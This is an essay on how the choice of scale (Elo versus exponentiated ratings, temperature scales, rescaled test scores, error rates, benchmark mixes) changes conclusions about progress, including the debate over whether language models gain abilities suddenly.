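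Some people in online debates about this question have claimed that the gap between a median chess player and Magnus Carlsen is more than a hundred times the gap between a very weak player and the median. Suppose Carlsen is rated 2850, the median player 1000 and the very weak player 0. The odds then favour Carlsen over the median player by about 42,000 to 1, and the median player over the very weak one by 316 to 1. Measured by these odds, the first gap is about 133 times the second.

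| Measure | Very weak player to median | Median to Carlsen | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,000 | 1,850 | 1.85 |
| Exponentiated rating | 315 | 13.3 million | 42,000 |
| Expected score against the very weak player | 49.7 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points | 0.006 |
| Pawn handicap, from Labelle's curve | 24 pawns | 12 pawns | 0.5 |

The last row shouldn't be taken too seriously, since a 24-pawn handicap would be worth more than half of a player's starting material. But as with the players rated 1600, 1800 and 2400, the choice of scale can make the upper gap look enormous or negligible.

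The figure of 133 comes from dividing one odds ratio by another. It isn't in the table because it isn't a ratio of distances on any of these scales. Successive odds multiply, so if somebody were as far above the median player as the median player is above the very weak one, and Carlsen were that far above this person in turn, Carlsen's odds against the median player would be 100,000 to 1. His actual odds are only 42,000 to 1, so the gap between Carlsen and the median player is less than twice the gap between the median player and the very weak one, not 133 times as large.

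Somebody who wants the upper gap to be huge can subtract exponentiated ratings instead. This is consistent, but strangely, it would make Carlsen's lead over a grandmaster rated 2600 more than three times that grandmaster's lead over a complete beginner. A person who finds this absurd is judging the scale by a view they already hold about which steps in chess skill are comparable.

The result also depends on which people we count. Most people don't play chess, so the median human and the worst human player both have roughly no skill. The lower gap is then close to zero on every scale, and the ratio of the upper gap to it can be arbitrarily large. If everybody first learned the rules and practised for a month, the median would change.

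For Yudkowsky's question, the useful comparison is with the time or effort it takes to build better machines. AI Impacts treats development effort as one way to measure the distance. Programs took forty years to improve from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, and using the exponentials of those ratings would not change that time. Progress in another field, or with another method, could be much faster.

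## Reasons for preferring one scale to another

Felten called the Elo rating the natural measure of chess skill, but "natural" can refer to several different merits. Apart from having convention behind it, a scale can be natural in at least five ways:

1. A unit means the same thing in every context, by some test other than the scale's own numbers.
2. Laws and trends are simple when one states them on the scale.
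3. Combining two things adds their numbers, as laying two rods end to end adds their lengths.
4. The unit corresponds to an outcome or a cost that people care about.
5. People readily understand the numbers.

The table gives rough marks to five measures of chess skill.

| | Same unit everywhere | Simple laws | Adds up | Outcome or cost | Easily understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | Yes, for odds | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
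| Exponentiated rating | Yes, for odds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Error rate | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Handicap | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Someone else might fill in a few entries differently, but no row would get five clear yeses. The two ratings differ little because both describe the same game results. Elo leads add up along a chain of players, and chess players understand roughly what a 200-point lead means, whereas few people could say what a strength of 316,228 means. Errors are easy to count, but some do much more damage than others. A pawn is easy to picture as a head start, but it helps a master far more than a beginner.

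A scale can do well on these criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Computing power scores best of the scales in the table, but it is probably the least convincing measure of skill because it measures what goes into a program, not how well it plays. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks sometimes played checkers worse than smaller ones.

### How thermometers came to agree

Temperature is the best example of a quantity for which people began with conflicting scales and ended with one. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint of 1693 that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standard. Makers later agreed on fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, that anybody could reproduce. But fixed points settle only the ends of the scale. Thermometers containing different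 liquids, all reading 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, disagreed in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

If something warms from 25 to 50 and then to 75 degrees on a mercury thermometer, the two increases are equal, but on a water thermometer they are 21 and 31 degrees. Near freezing, the water thermometer's readings aren't even in the right order, because water shrinks as it warms to about 4°C.

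Finding out which liquid expands evenly requires knowing the true temperatures, which in turn requires a thermometer. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. When he calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this.

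In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a test that required much less theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is any good, instruments of that type should at least agree with each other. According to NYU's notes, when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air.

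Regnault's test didn't show that air expands evenly, because air thermometers all relabelled with the same increasing function would still have agreed with each other. Mareš (2016), in *Do we know what the temperature is?*, points out that any order-preserving numbering of hotness is an empirical temperature scale, so physicists need further criteria to choose one. Chess ratings are in a similar position. Sonas found nearly the same gap between two groups of players whether he used opponents rated 1400 or 1800. This is the kind of agreement Regnault wanted, but exponentiated ratings would have passed the same test.

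### Thomson's two scales

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, and he based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from something hot to something cold. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on air or steam.

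Thomson therefore defined a degree so that a unit of heat descending by one degree produces the same work anywhere on his scale, and "all degrees have the same value". This meets the first criterion in the list, and the test of equality, the work produced, comes from outside the scale. On the air thermometer, the same descent of one degree produced less work at high temperatures than at low ones.

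In 1854 Thomson adopted a different definition, which underlies the modern Kelvin scale. It makes the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in to the heat it gives off. In modern terms, the two scales give these formulas for the share of the heat that a perfect engine turns into work:

1854 scale: share = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

1848 scale: share = 1 − 2^(−difference in temperature / 222)

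For an engine running between boiling water and melting ice, the temperatures are 373 and 273 on the 1854 scale and 100 and 0 on the 1848 scale. Both formulas give an efficiency of 27%, but the 1854 formula uses the ratio of the temperatures and the 1848 formula uses their difference. The two chess ratings differ in the same way. The 1848 scale is a logarithm of the 1854 scale, so it puts absolute zero at minus infinity, and a rise of 222 degrees on it doubles the Kelvin temperature, as a gain of 120 Elo points doubles the odds.

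Carnot's theory of perfect engines gave physicists a reason to reject alcohol and water as standards, but it didn't settle which of Thomson's two scales to use, one of which is an exponential of the other. The later scale had the advantage of agreeing closely with the air thermometers already in use. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) presents the choice as one of elegance, since Kelvin could relabel a scale with any increasing function and chose the function that simplified the theory. The later scale also fits other laws. For example, the volume of an ideal gas at constant pressure is proportional to its Kelvin temperature. Since 2019, the official definition of the kelvin has also tied it to energy.

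Chess offers few strong reasons for preferring one scale of skill to another. Exponentiated ratings follow simple power laws in computing power, but the exponent changes from game to game. Perfect play could provide a fixed point, but Regan's straight-line estimates of its rating range from 3193 to more than 5000.

Physicists also had to start with instruments they knew were faulty. Regnault's air thermometer contained thin tubes whose temperature he measured with mercury thermometers, which his own results had discredited. He could do this because the tubes held so little air that the error hardly mattered. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists begin with an imperfect standard and use what they learn from it to correct it. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that, in Chang's view, Regnault never had a final proof and at some point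 had to judge that the agreement was good enough. BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, still requires corrections for the ways real thermometers depart from the ideal model.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* allows that measures of intelligence could improve as temperature scales did, but is not optimistic. Most thermometer liquids expand at nearly steady rates, so their scales differed only slightly, while different measures of AI can produce curves with entirely different shapes. AI also has few fixed points, and people disagree about which systems are capable far more than they ever did about what is hot. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) similarly argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of a good life. Skill at chess is much better defined than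 either intelligence or a good life, so the prospects for measuring it are better, but it still lacks a theory like Carnot's.

### When a rescaling reverses the finding

Education researchers also lack such a theory, and they often compare the sizes of gaps between groups of pupils. In the 2000s the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that Black children in the United States started school modestly behind white children but fell much further behind by third grade. Bond and Lang asked how much the growth in this gap depended on the scale of the tests in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013).

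They begin with an invented example in which children pass through four stages: A (no skills), B (reciting the alphabet), C (recognising letters) and D (reading). Two Black children are at stages A and C, and two white children are at B and C. A year later, each child has moved up one stage. The gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

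| Values given to A, B, C and D | Gap in the first year | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.15 | 0 |

Values shown as equal in the table are only almost equal, so all three scales keep the stages in order. The gap between the same children is constant, growing or vanishing, depending on the scale.

Bond and Lang then did this with real scores. One survey gave scores on the Peabody reading test (PIAT) for about 2,800 children in each grade. Another, the ECLS-K, followed 11,414 children from the start of kindergarten. For each test, they searched a flexible family of order-preserving curves for the ones that made the gap, measured in standard deviations, grow least and most. They also looked for a scale on which early scores best predicted later ones.

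| Scale | PIAT, kindergarten | PIAT, third grade | ECLS-K, kindergarten | ECLS-K, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

On the published PIAT scale, the gap more than doubles, but under one rescaling it nearly disappears by third grade. The extreme scales treat most scores as nearly equal and put large jumps between a few of them, so one could dismiss them as contrived. Bond and Lang reply that such scales might suit kindergartners, who may differ mainly in whether they have a few basic skills.

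The scale chosen for prediction is harder to dismiss, because Bond and Lang did not choose it for its effect on the gap. It raises the correlation between a vocabulary test at age three and the PIAT in kindergarten only from 0.32 to 0.35, yet the growth of the gap disappears. However, about 18% of third graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, and the kindergarten data provide no basis for spacing those scores. On the ECLS-K, the gap still grows on the predictive scale, by 0.26 compared with the published 0.35, but only after first grade. The reported growth before the end of first grade therefore seems doubtful, but some of the later growth may well be real.

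### Tying scores to later schooling and earnings

If the numbers on a test are arbitrary, one can replace them with numbers that aren't. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each score with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. If children who scored 11 went on to complete 10.6 years on average, a score of 11 became 10.6. In every grade, a gap of one unit then means one year of expected schooling.

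At first the gap still seemed to grow, from 0.20 years of schooling in kindergarten to 0.60 in third grade on a test of recognising letters and words. But anchoring pulls scores on a noisy test towards the middle, because when luck largely determines who scores well, high and low scorers end up with nearly the same schooling on average. Kindergarten tests are the noisiest, so anchoring shrinks their gaps the most.

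Bond and Lang used each child's result on an earlier test to estimate the shrinkage, then enlarged the gaps to undo it. The corrected gap on the same reading test was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade. In mathematics it fell from 1.24 years to 0.89 between the same grades, a change that could be due to chance. After the correction, they found no evidence that the gap grows.

Anchoring scores to expected schooling is an improvement because it gives them a meaningful unit, but Bond and Lang knew the completed schooling of only 3,853 of the 7,343 children in their sample, and those children had relatively young mothers. A more serious problem is that an anchored score includes the effects of what usually happens to a child later. If children with low scores go on to worse schools, their expected schooling is lower, and the method counts the effect of those schools as part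 of the kindergarten gap. A constant gap therefore doesn't mean that later schools make no difference.

One also has to choose the anchor. Counting years of schooling treats every year as equally valuable. Bond and Lang wanted to use earnings, but their sample was too young, so they used the average logarithm of earnings at each level of education. On that scale, the kindergarten gap in mathematics was worth roughly 17% of earnings.

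Even with good data on earnings, one would have to choose between earnings and their logarithm, which Bond and Lang call "essentially a welfare judgment". Suppose three pupils will earn $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 a year. The second gap is twice the first in dollars and equal to it in logarithms. The dispute about Elo ratings is similar, but with earnings people can argue about what they want. Somebody who thinks an extra $20,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one has a reason to prefer the logarithm.

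### From 2% errors to 1%

Bond and Lang's results support Liedes's view that one can only rank intelligences. Felten replied that error rate is a clear natural measure for tasks such as image recognition. He was right that an error rate isn't arbitrary in the way a rating is, because it is a count with a true zero.

But a clear count doesn't determine how much better one system is than another. An improvement from 20% errors to 10% is ten times as large in percentage points as one from 2% to 1%, yet both halve the error rate.

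| What one counts | 20% to 10% | 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes avoided per hundred images | 10 | 1 |
| Number of times the error rate halves | 1 | 1 |
| Increase in the average number of images per mistake | 5 | 50 |
| Increase in the chance of getting 50 images right in a row | 0.5 percentage points | 24 percentage points |

All four rows use the same error rates, but the earlier improvement is ten times as large as the later one in the first row, equal to it in the second, a tenth of its size in the third and almost negligible in the last. A reader who replied to Felten on the Princeton CITP page similarly asked whether scoring 75% on a maths test makes somebody 50% better at maths than a person who scores 50%. If we count wrong answers instead, the better student makes half as many mistakes, which sounds more like being twice as good.

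The same reader noted that once systems have solved the easy cases, only the hard ones remain. The error rate therefore depends on which images are in the test as well as on the system. Suppose a test has 10,000 images and a new system reduces the mistakes from 200 to 100, or from 2% to 1%. If the testers remove 5,000 easy images that both the old and new systems recognise, the rates become 4% and 2%. The error rate still halves, but the improvement is now two percentage points instead of one.

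Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If 100 of the original images had the wrong label, and both systems recognised what was really in them, the test counted 100 correct answers from each system as mistakes. With the labels corrected, the older system made 100 mistakes and the new one made none. The difference is still one percentage point, but the new system has eliminated the older one's mistakes rather than halved them.

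Felten's reply therefore works once the consequences of mistakes are specified. If every mistake costs a company the same amount, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves a tenth as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%, and percentage points are the right unit. Felten's own model of the value of a decision assumed a fixed cost per mistake. If a machine must get 50 decisions right in a row to be useful, the cut from 2% to 1% is worth far more than the earlier one. The error rate is a natural measure of mistakes, but using it to measure intelligence at recognising images needs a further argument.

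### Extending a trend

Liedes also thought it misguided to treat the growth of any such metric as evidence of a general trend. A puzzle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s shows why this worry is serious. He called an object "grue" if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits both patterns equally well, but we would expect emeralds not examined before the date to be green under the first pattern and blue under the second.

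One can do the same with chess ratings. Suppose the best program has gained 50 Elo points a year for decades and has just reached 3400. Define a "bent" rating that equals the Elo rating up to 3400 and then rises by two points for each Elo point above that. The record so far is the same straight line on both scales. Extending the line by ten years gives 3900 on either scale, but a bent rating of 3900 is an Elo rating of only 3650.

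| Scale on which the line stays straight | Elo rating in ten years | Expected score against today's program |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 3900 | 95% |
| Bent rating | 3650 | 81% |

These forecasts predict different results for actual games, so the choice of scale affects more than presentation. No program has yet been rated above 3400, so the record doesn't favour any one forecast. Anyone who extends the trend must therefore already prefer one scale.

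The bent rating seems artificial to people used to Elo ratings because it has a kink at 3400. Somebody who had grown up with bent ratings would say that Elo ratings have the kink, since they begin to rise only half as fast at that point. Goodman made the same observation about "green", which a speaker used to "grue" would have to define with a date. His answer was that we should rely on terms that people have long used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. Of the two ratings, only Elo is entrenched in this sense.

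Entrenchment doesn't help Felten against his critics, though, because exponentiated ratings have an even longer record of predicting games. The two scales also don't have to give different forecasts. If the program's growth of 33% a year on the exponentiated scale continues for ten years, its Elo rating will reach 3900, the same rating we get by extending the straight line on the Elo scale. A straight line on the exponentiated scale would give a different forecast, but the past record already rules out such a line.

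Goodman's problem is therefore a reason to distrust long extrapolations on any scale unless something besides the past trend supports them. For chess, Felten could point to the limit set by perfect play, which exists whether the ratings are Elo, exponentiated or bent.

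## When a change of metric needs a reason

Felten defended Elo ratings partly by asking why anyone should switch to a different metric for thinking about AI. If the question is fair, he doesn't have to prove that Elo is the right scale, because the people who prefer another one have to justify the change. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Chess players had settled on Elo ratings before anyone used them to argue about AI.
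2. Keeping a metric that people already use protects against picking one to suit a conclusion.
3. The argument about AI asks the metric to do the same job that it does in chess.
4. So anyone who switches to a different metric owes a reason.

Chess federations had settled on Elo, but a scale can become standard partly by accident. One of Elo's objections to ratio ratings was that they are awkward to average, a problem for federations that hardly matters when studying the progress of machines. Statisticians had been using exponentiated ratings for longer than federations had been using Elo.

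The protection against cherry-picking is useful because it excludes made-to-order scales, such as the bent rating with its kink at 3400. However, most activities have several established metrics, and people can still choose among those. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight ways to measure progress in cotton gins, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of worker injuries. In 2018, someone could have used a respectable measure of chess progress, the share of points that programs take from grandmasters, and reported that progress had ended years earlier.

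Ratings are much less likely to serve the same purpose for chess federations as for measuring AI progress. Federations use them to make fair sections and predict scores, so equal gaps only have to mean equal winning chances. Felten wanted to know whether growing computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, which requires equal gaps to mean equal improvements. Machines' ratings are also now outside the range for which Arpad Elo built the scale, and the gaps between the best machines depend heavily on the choice of openings.

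Even if Felten's premises were all true, only people who propose another metric would have to justify the change. The readers who said that chess programs had really improved exponentially do have to, but Liedes doesn't, because he thought that neither curve meant anything and wasn't proposing another metric. Felten needs a separate reason for treating the straight line as a fact about intelligence.

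Most AI tasks have no established metric. Chess has kept the same kind of rating since 1960, but a reader on the Princeton CITP page pointed out that AI researchers move on to harder problems once they have solved one well enough. Whoever draws the first graph for a new task is also choosing a metric, and should justify that choice just as someone who changes the metric later should.

### Good and bad reasons

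One good reason to change a metric is that scores have reached a ceiling. When nearly all balanced games between chess programs ended in draws, testers adopted unbalanced openings, which still showed which program was stronger. A new purpose is also a good reason. An accountant choosing software needs every digit of a sum to be right, so the share of completely correct sums is a sensible measure. A researcher who wants to know whether a program is getting closer to doing arithmetic will learn more from the number of wrong digits.

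One metric may also predict better than another. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of small and large language models trained on 25 collections of text. With measures based on the probability a model gives to the right answer, the large models' results on five benchmarks were more than 80% predictable from small models that used 0.01% of the computing power.

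Preferring the look of the new curve is a bad reason to change metrics. A smooth curve is useful if it helps forecast unseen results, but a curve can also be smooth because the metric misses the change one is looking for.

The readers who preferred ExpElo could have justified it by a new purpose. Felten was comparing chess programs with computing power, whose growth he gave in percent per year, and it seems reasonable to want a percentage for both. But the percentage depends on the base of the exponential, so these readers would also have to explain why chess programs improve by 33% a year rather than 15%.

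### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

The best-known dispute about a change of metric in AI concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives one of their examples, a test of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Small models did very poorly, and accuracy suddenly began to rise once training used more than about 10^22 arithmetic operations.

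Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and their average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as they get larger. In the paper's simple model, if a language model must get five tokens right to earn any credit, and gets each one right with probability p, it earns the credit with probability of roughly p^5.

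Suppose that the prediction error is 2 for a model with 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The chance of getting one digit right is e^(−error), which gives these results for a five-digit answer:

| Parameters | One digit right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
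| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The third column looks like a sudden ability and the last one like steady progress. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about half the time. But both columns are calculated from each model's chance of getting a digit right, and they put the models in the same order. As in the dispute about Elo and ExpElo, the arithmetic alone doesn't make either column the true one.

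The paper is persuasive because Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from their model and tested them. They asked four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers were four or five digits long, the ability appeared suddenly as the models got larger if scoring was all-or-nothing. When the researchers counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same answers showed smooth improvement.

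They then kept the all-or-nothing scoring and generated many more questions. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as predicted. The earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a very low score from zero. This result is stronger evidence than the smooth curve because it doesn't depend on preferring a new metric.

For other models, only published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, were available. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of sudden jumps. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only when the answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model gives the right option the highest probability.

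The 92% is the share of jumps that occurred under the two suspect metrics, not the share that became smooth under a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the models whose answers were public. They rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks where the models' scores had seemed to jump. When they replaced the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

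They also created jumps deliberately by changing the scoring. Small image-recognition networks improve gradually at recognising handwritten digits, but they seem to acquire the ability suddenly if they get credit only for ten correct digits in a row. In another demonstration, a reconstructed picture counted as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff. These results show that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in the literature. The researchers say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they accept that the best metric may depend on what people want.

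### Jumps that graded scoring doesn't remove

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave one of the most direct replies in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of various sizes on the same kind of text and plotted their results on 12 sets of questions against pretraining loss (the average error in predicting text) instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

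Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with graded metrics, and the turning point remained. The probability of the right answer stayed at chance until the same loss. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain that this is misleading, because the score also improves when a model only becomes less overconfident. With four options, a model that always gives one option 100% probability, and is right a quarter of the time, has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, a large improvement, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. The smooth curves for LaMDA, which rest on the same score, may therefore include some improvement of this kind.

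They found that scores started rising late but climbed gradually after the turning point. The late start may also partly reflect the form of the test. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that scores on MMLU, the English exam questions, jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format. A model might have learned some of the answers before it can reliably pick a letter.

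In a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues complicated the original advice to use graded scores. They examined each step that turns a model's raw probabilities into a mark on a question. For about 90% of the questions in one science test, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. Turning the logarithm back into a probability left the rank correlations unchanged, as any increasing function must. But when they compared the right answer only with the wrong options on offer, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%, and using the Brier score didn't restore it. This step does more than rescale the score, because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options,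 which have to be predicted separately.

Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed among models of the same size. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model could add the longer numbers. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but somebody who trained only one model of each size would often see a jump.

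The clusters remained when a graded measure of error replaced scoring by exact answers. They also appeared in an experiment that further trained 80 partly reset copies of a language model with half a billion parameters. Some copies then scored near zero on MMLU, and others reached the 25% expected from guessing, or better. Copies of a model three times as large all reached about 25% or more. Rescaling can move two clusters closer together, but if no model scores between two values, no increasing function will put a model between them. Where clusters overlap, though, even the number of peaks in the distribution can depend on the scale.

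By 2026 few people could defend either of the original extremes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that small models improve abruptly at random points in training, when they learn which earlier parts of a text are relevant to a task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since others appear in graded scores and in the models' internal workings. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. In some controlled experiments, many components improved gradually and only their combined effect was sudden, so a sharp change in the total doesn't require a sharp change in any part.

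### Jumps as years of progress

To compare jumps across technologies as different as bridges and explosives, AI Impacts measures each jump by how long the previous trend would have taken to get as far. In an example on its methodology page, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

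Years mean the same thing for any technology, and they don't depend on whether one measures a bridge in feet or metres. But the method still needs a trend line. If the quantity grew from 400 to 600 over the previous century, one could also describe that as about 0.4% growth a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 takes 71 years, and the jump shrinks from 95 years to 66.

For chess, the choice between Elo and its exponential need not matter. Suppose the best program gains 50 Elo points a year for ten years and then 200 at once. The jump equals four years of earlier progress on both scales, because the exponentiated rating grows by 33% a year and then jumps by a factor of 3.16. The scales disagree only if we fit a straight line to the exponentiated ratings. These rise from 1 to 17.8 over the ten years, an average of 1.68 a year, so the jump to 56.2 would count as 23 years of progress. AI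 Impacts avoids this by fitting an exponential to curves that bend upwards. A jump measured in years therefore stays the same size when the scale changes, as long as the trend line is rescaled as well.

Other curves are harder to accommodate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses the SS *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a finite date. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

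Rescaling can't undo every effect of the choice of metric. The first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous jump in speed for a 140-character message, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight, about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed only counted on this metric once they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Similarly, all-or-nothing scoring gives a language model no credit for getting four digits out of five right.

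Across 37 technological trends, Grace counts ten events that clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its past trend. This shows that large jumps happen, but not how often, because AI Impacts looked for technologies and metrics that seemed likely to contain them.

### Straight lines after the fact

A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a more general complaint while discussing a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects progress to be fairly continuous. The reader was willing to believe that the Elo ratings of DeepMind's Go programs had risen steadily inside the company, even though their success looked sudden to outsiders. But the reader wrote that there will always be some metric, group or range of dates for which one can say afterwards that "a straight line (more or less) fits this".

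Any record that keeps rising can be made into a straight line by choosing the right metric. For example, if every program's score is the date when somebody first built a program that strong, the best program's score rises by exactly one year per year. The graph would be straight whatever happened, so it can't be used to predict anything. People can also choose a metric that creates an artificial jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with handwritten digits.

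AI Impacts' method is less open to this complaint because it compares each new result with a trend based only on earlier ones. But its researchers chose the shape and starting date of many trends already knowing the later results, so their choices could create or hide a jump.

### Rules for switching

The best protection is to choose the metric before the results come in, along with the period, the shape of the trend and how large a departure from it would count as a jump. Naming the scale isn't enough. In 2018 Felten forecast that chess programs' Elo ratings would level off within a couple of years, but he didn't specify a rating list, time limit or set of openings, and whether he was right depends partly on those choices.

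Anyone who changes the metric later should report results on both the old and new scales and explain what the new one is for. Publishing the individual answers also helps, since Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore LaMDA only because its answers were available. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, test questions or prompt changes, and looking for measurements inside the model that begin to change before the visible jump.

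Finally, authors can say which of their claims depend on the scale. The table assumes that the new scale is a strictly increasing function of the old one.

| Claim | Does it survive the rescaling? |
|---|---|
| The larger model does better | Yes |
| Scores stayed exactly flat up to a certain size | Yes |
| No training run landed between two given scores | Yes |
| Progress was linear, exponential or accelerating | No |
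| The latest gain was larger than the one before | No |
| A jump was worth four years of progress | Only if the trend line is rescaled too |

The claim about flat scores needs particular care, because a short test can make slow progress look like no progress. GPT-3's smaller versions seemed unable to do the longer sums until someone tested them on enough questions.

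## Benchmark scores and capability indices

AI researchers usually measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the percentage a model gets right. The model with the higher percentage is probably better, but the percentages don't show how much better, because the size of a gain depends on how many tasks the benchmark has at each level of difficulty.

Suppose that maths problems come in five levels of difficulty, and that each year's best model solves one more level than the last. Three tests of 100 problems contain the levels in different proportions:

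| Year | 20 problems at every level | 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 problems | 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same models seem to improve steadily on the evenly mixed test, make a breakthrough in the third year on the test with mostly medium problems, and slow down from the start on the test with mostly easy ones. The evenly mixed test may not be the right one either, because the five levels may not be equally far apart in difficulty.

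### A grab bag of maths problems

The writer Lizka Vaintrob makes this point with FrontierMath, a set of 300 maths problems that are very hard for most people. A model that solves half of them is probably better at maths than one that solves a third, but it would be silly to call it halfway to automating mathematics. A new model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. Its developers may have found a much better way to train models in mathematics, or the 60 problems may all have required one skill that earlier models lacked. One has to look at the problems themselves to find out, and the percentage is then of little use.

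Which of two models scores higher can depend on the test's mix of easier and harder problems. Vaintrob describes one model that solves about 40% of the easier FrontierMath problems and 20% of the hardest, and another that solves 60% and 5%. On a test with 80 easier problems and 20 of the hardest, the first model would solve about 36 problems and the second 49. With 20 easier problems and 80 of the hardest, the first would solve about 24 and the second 16.

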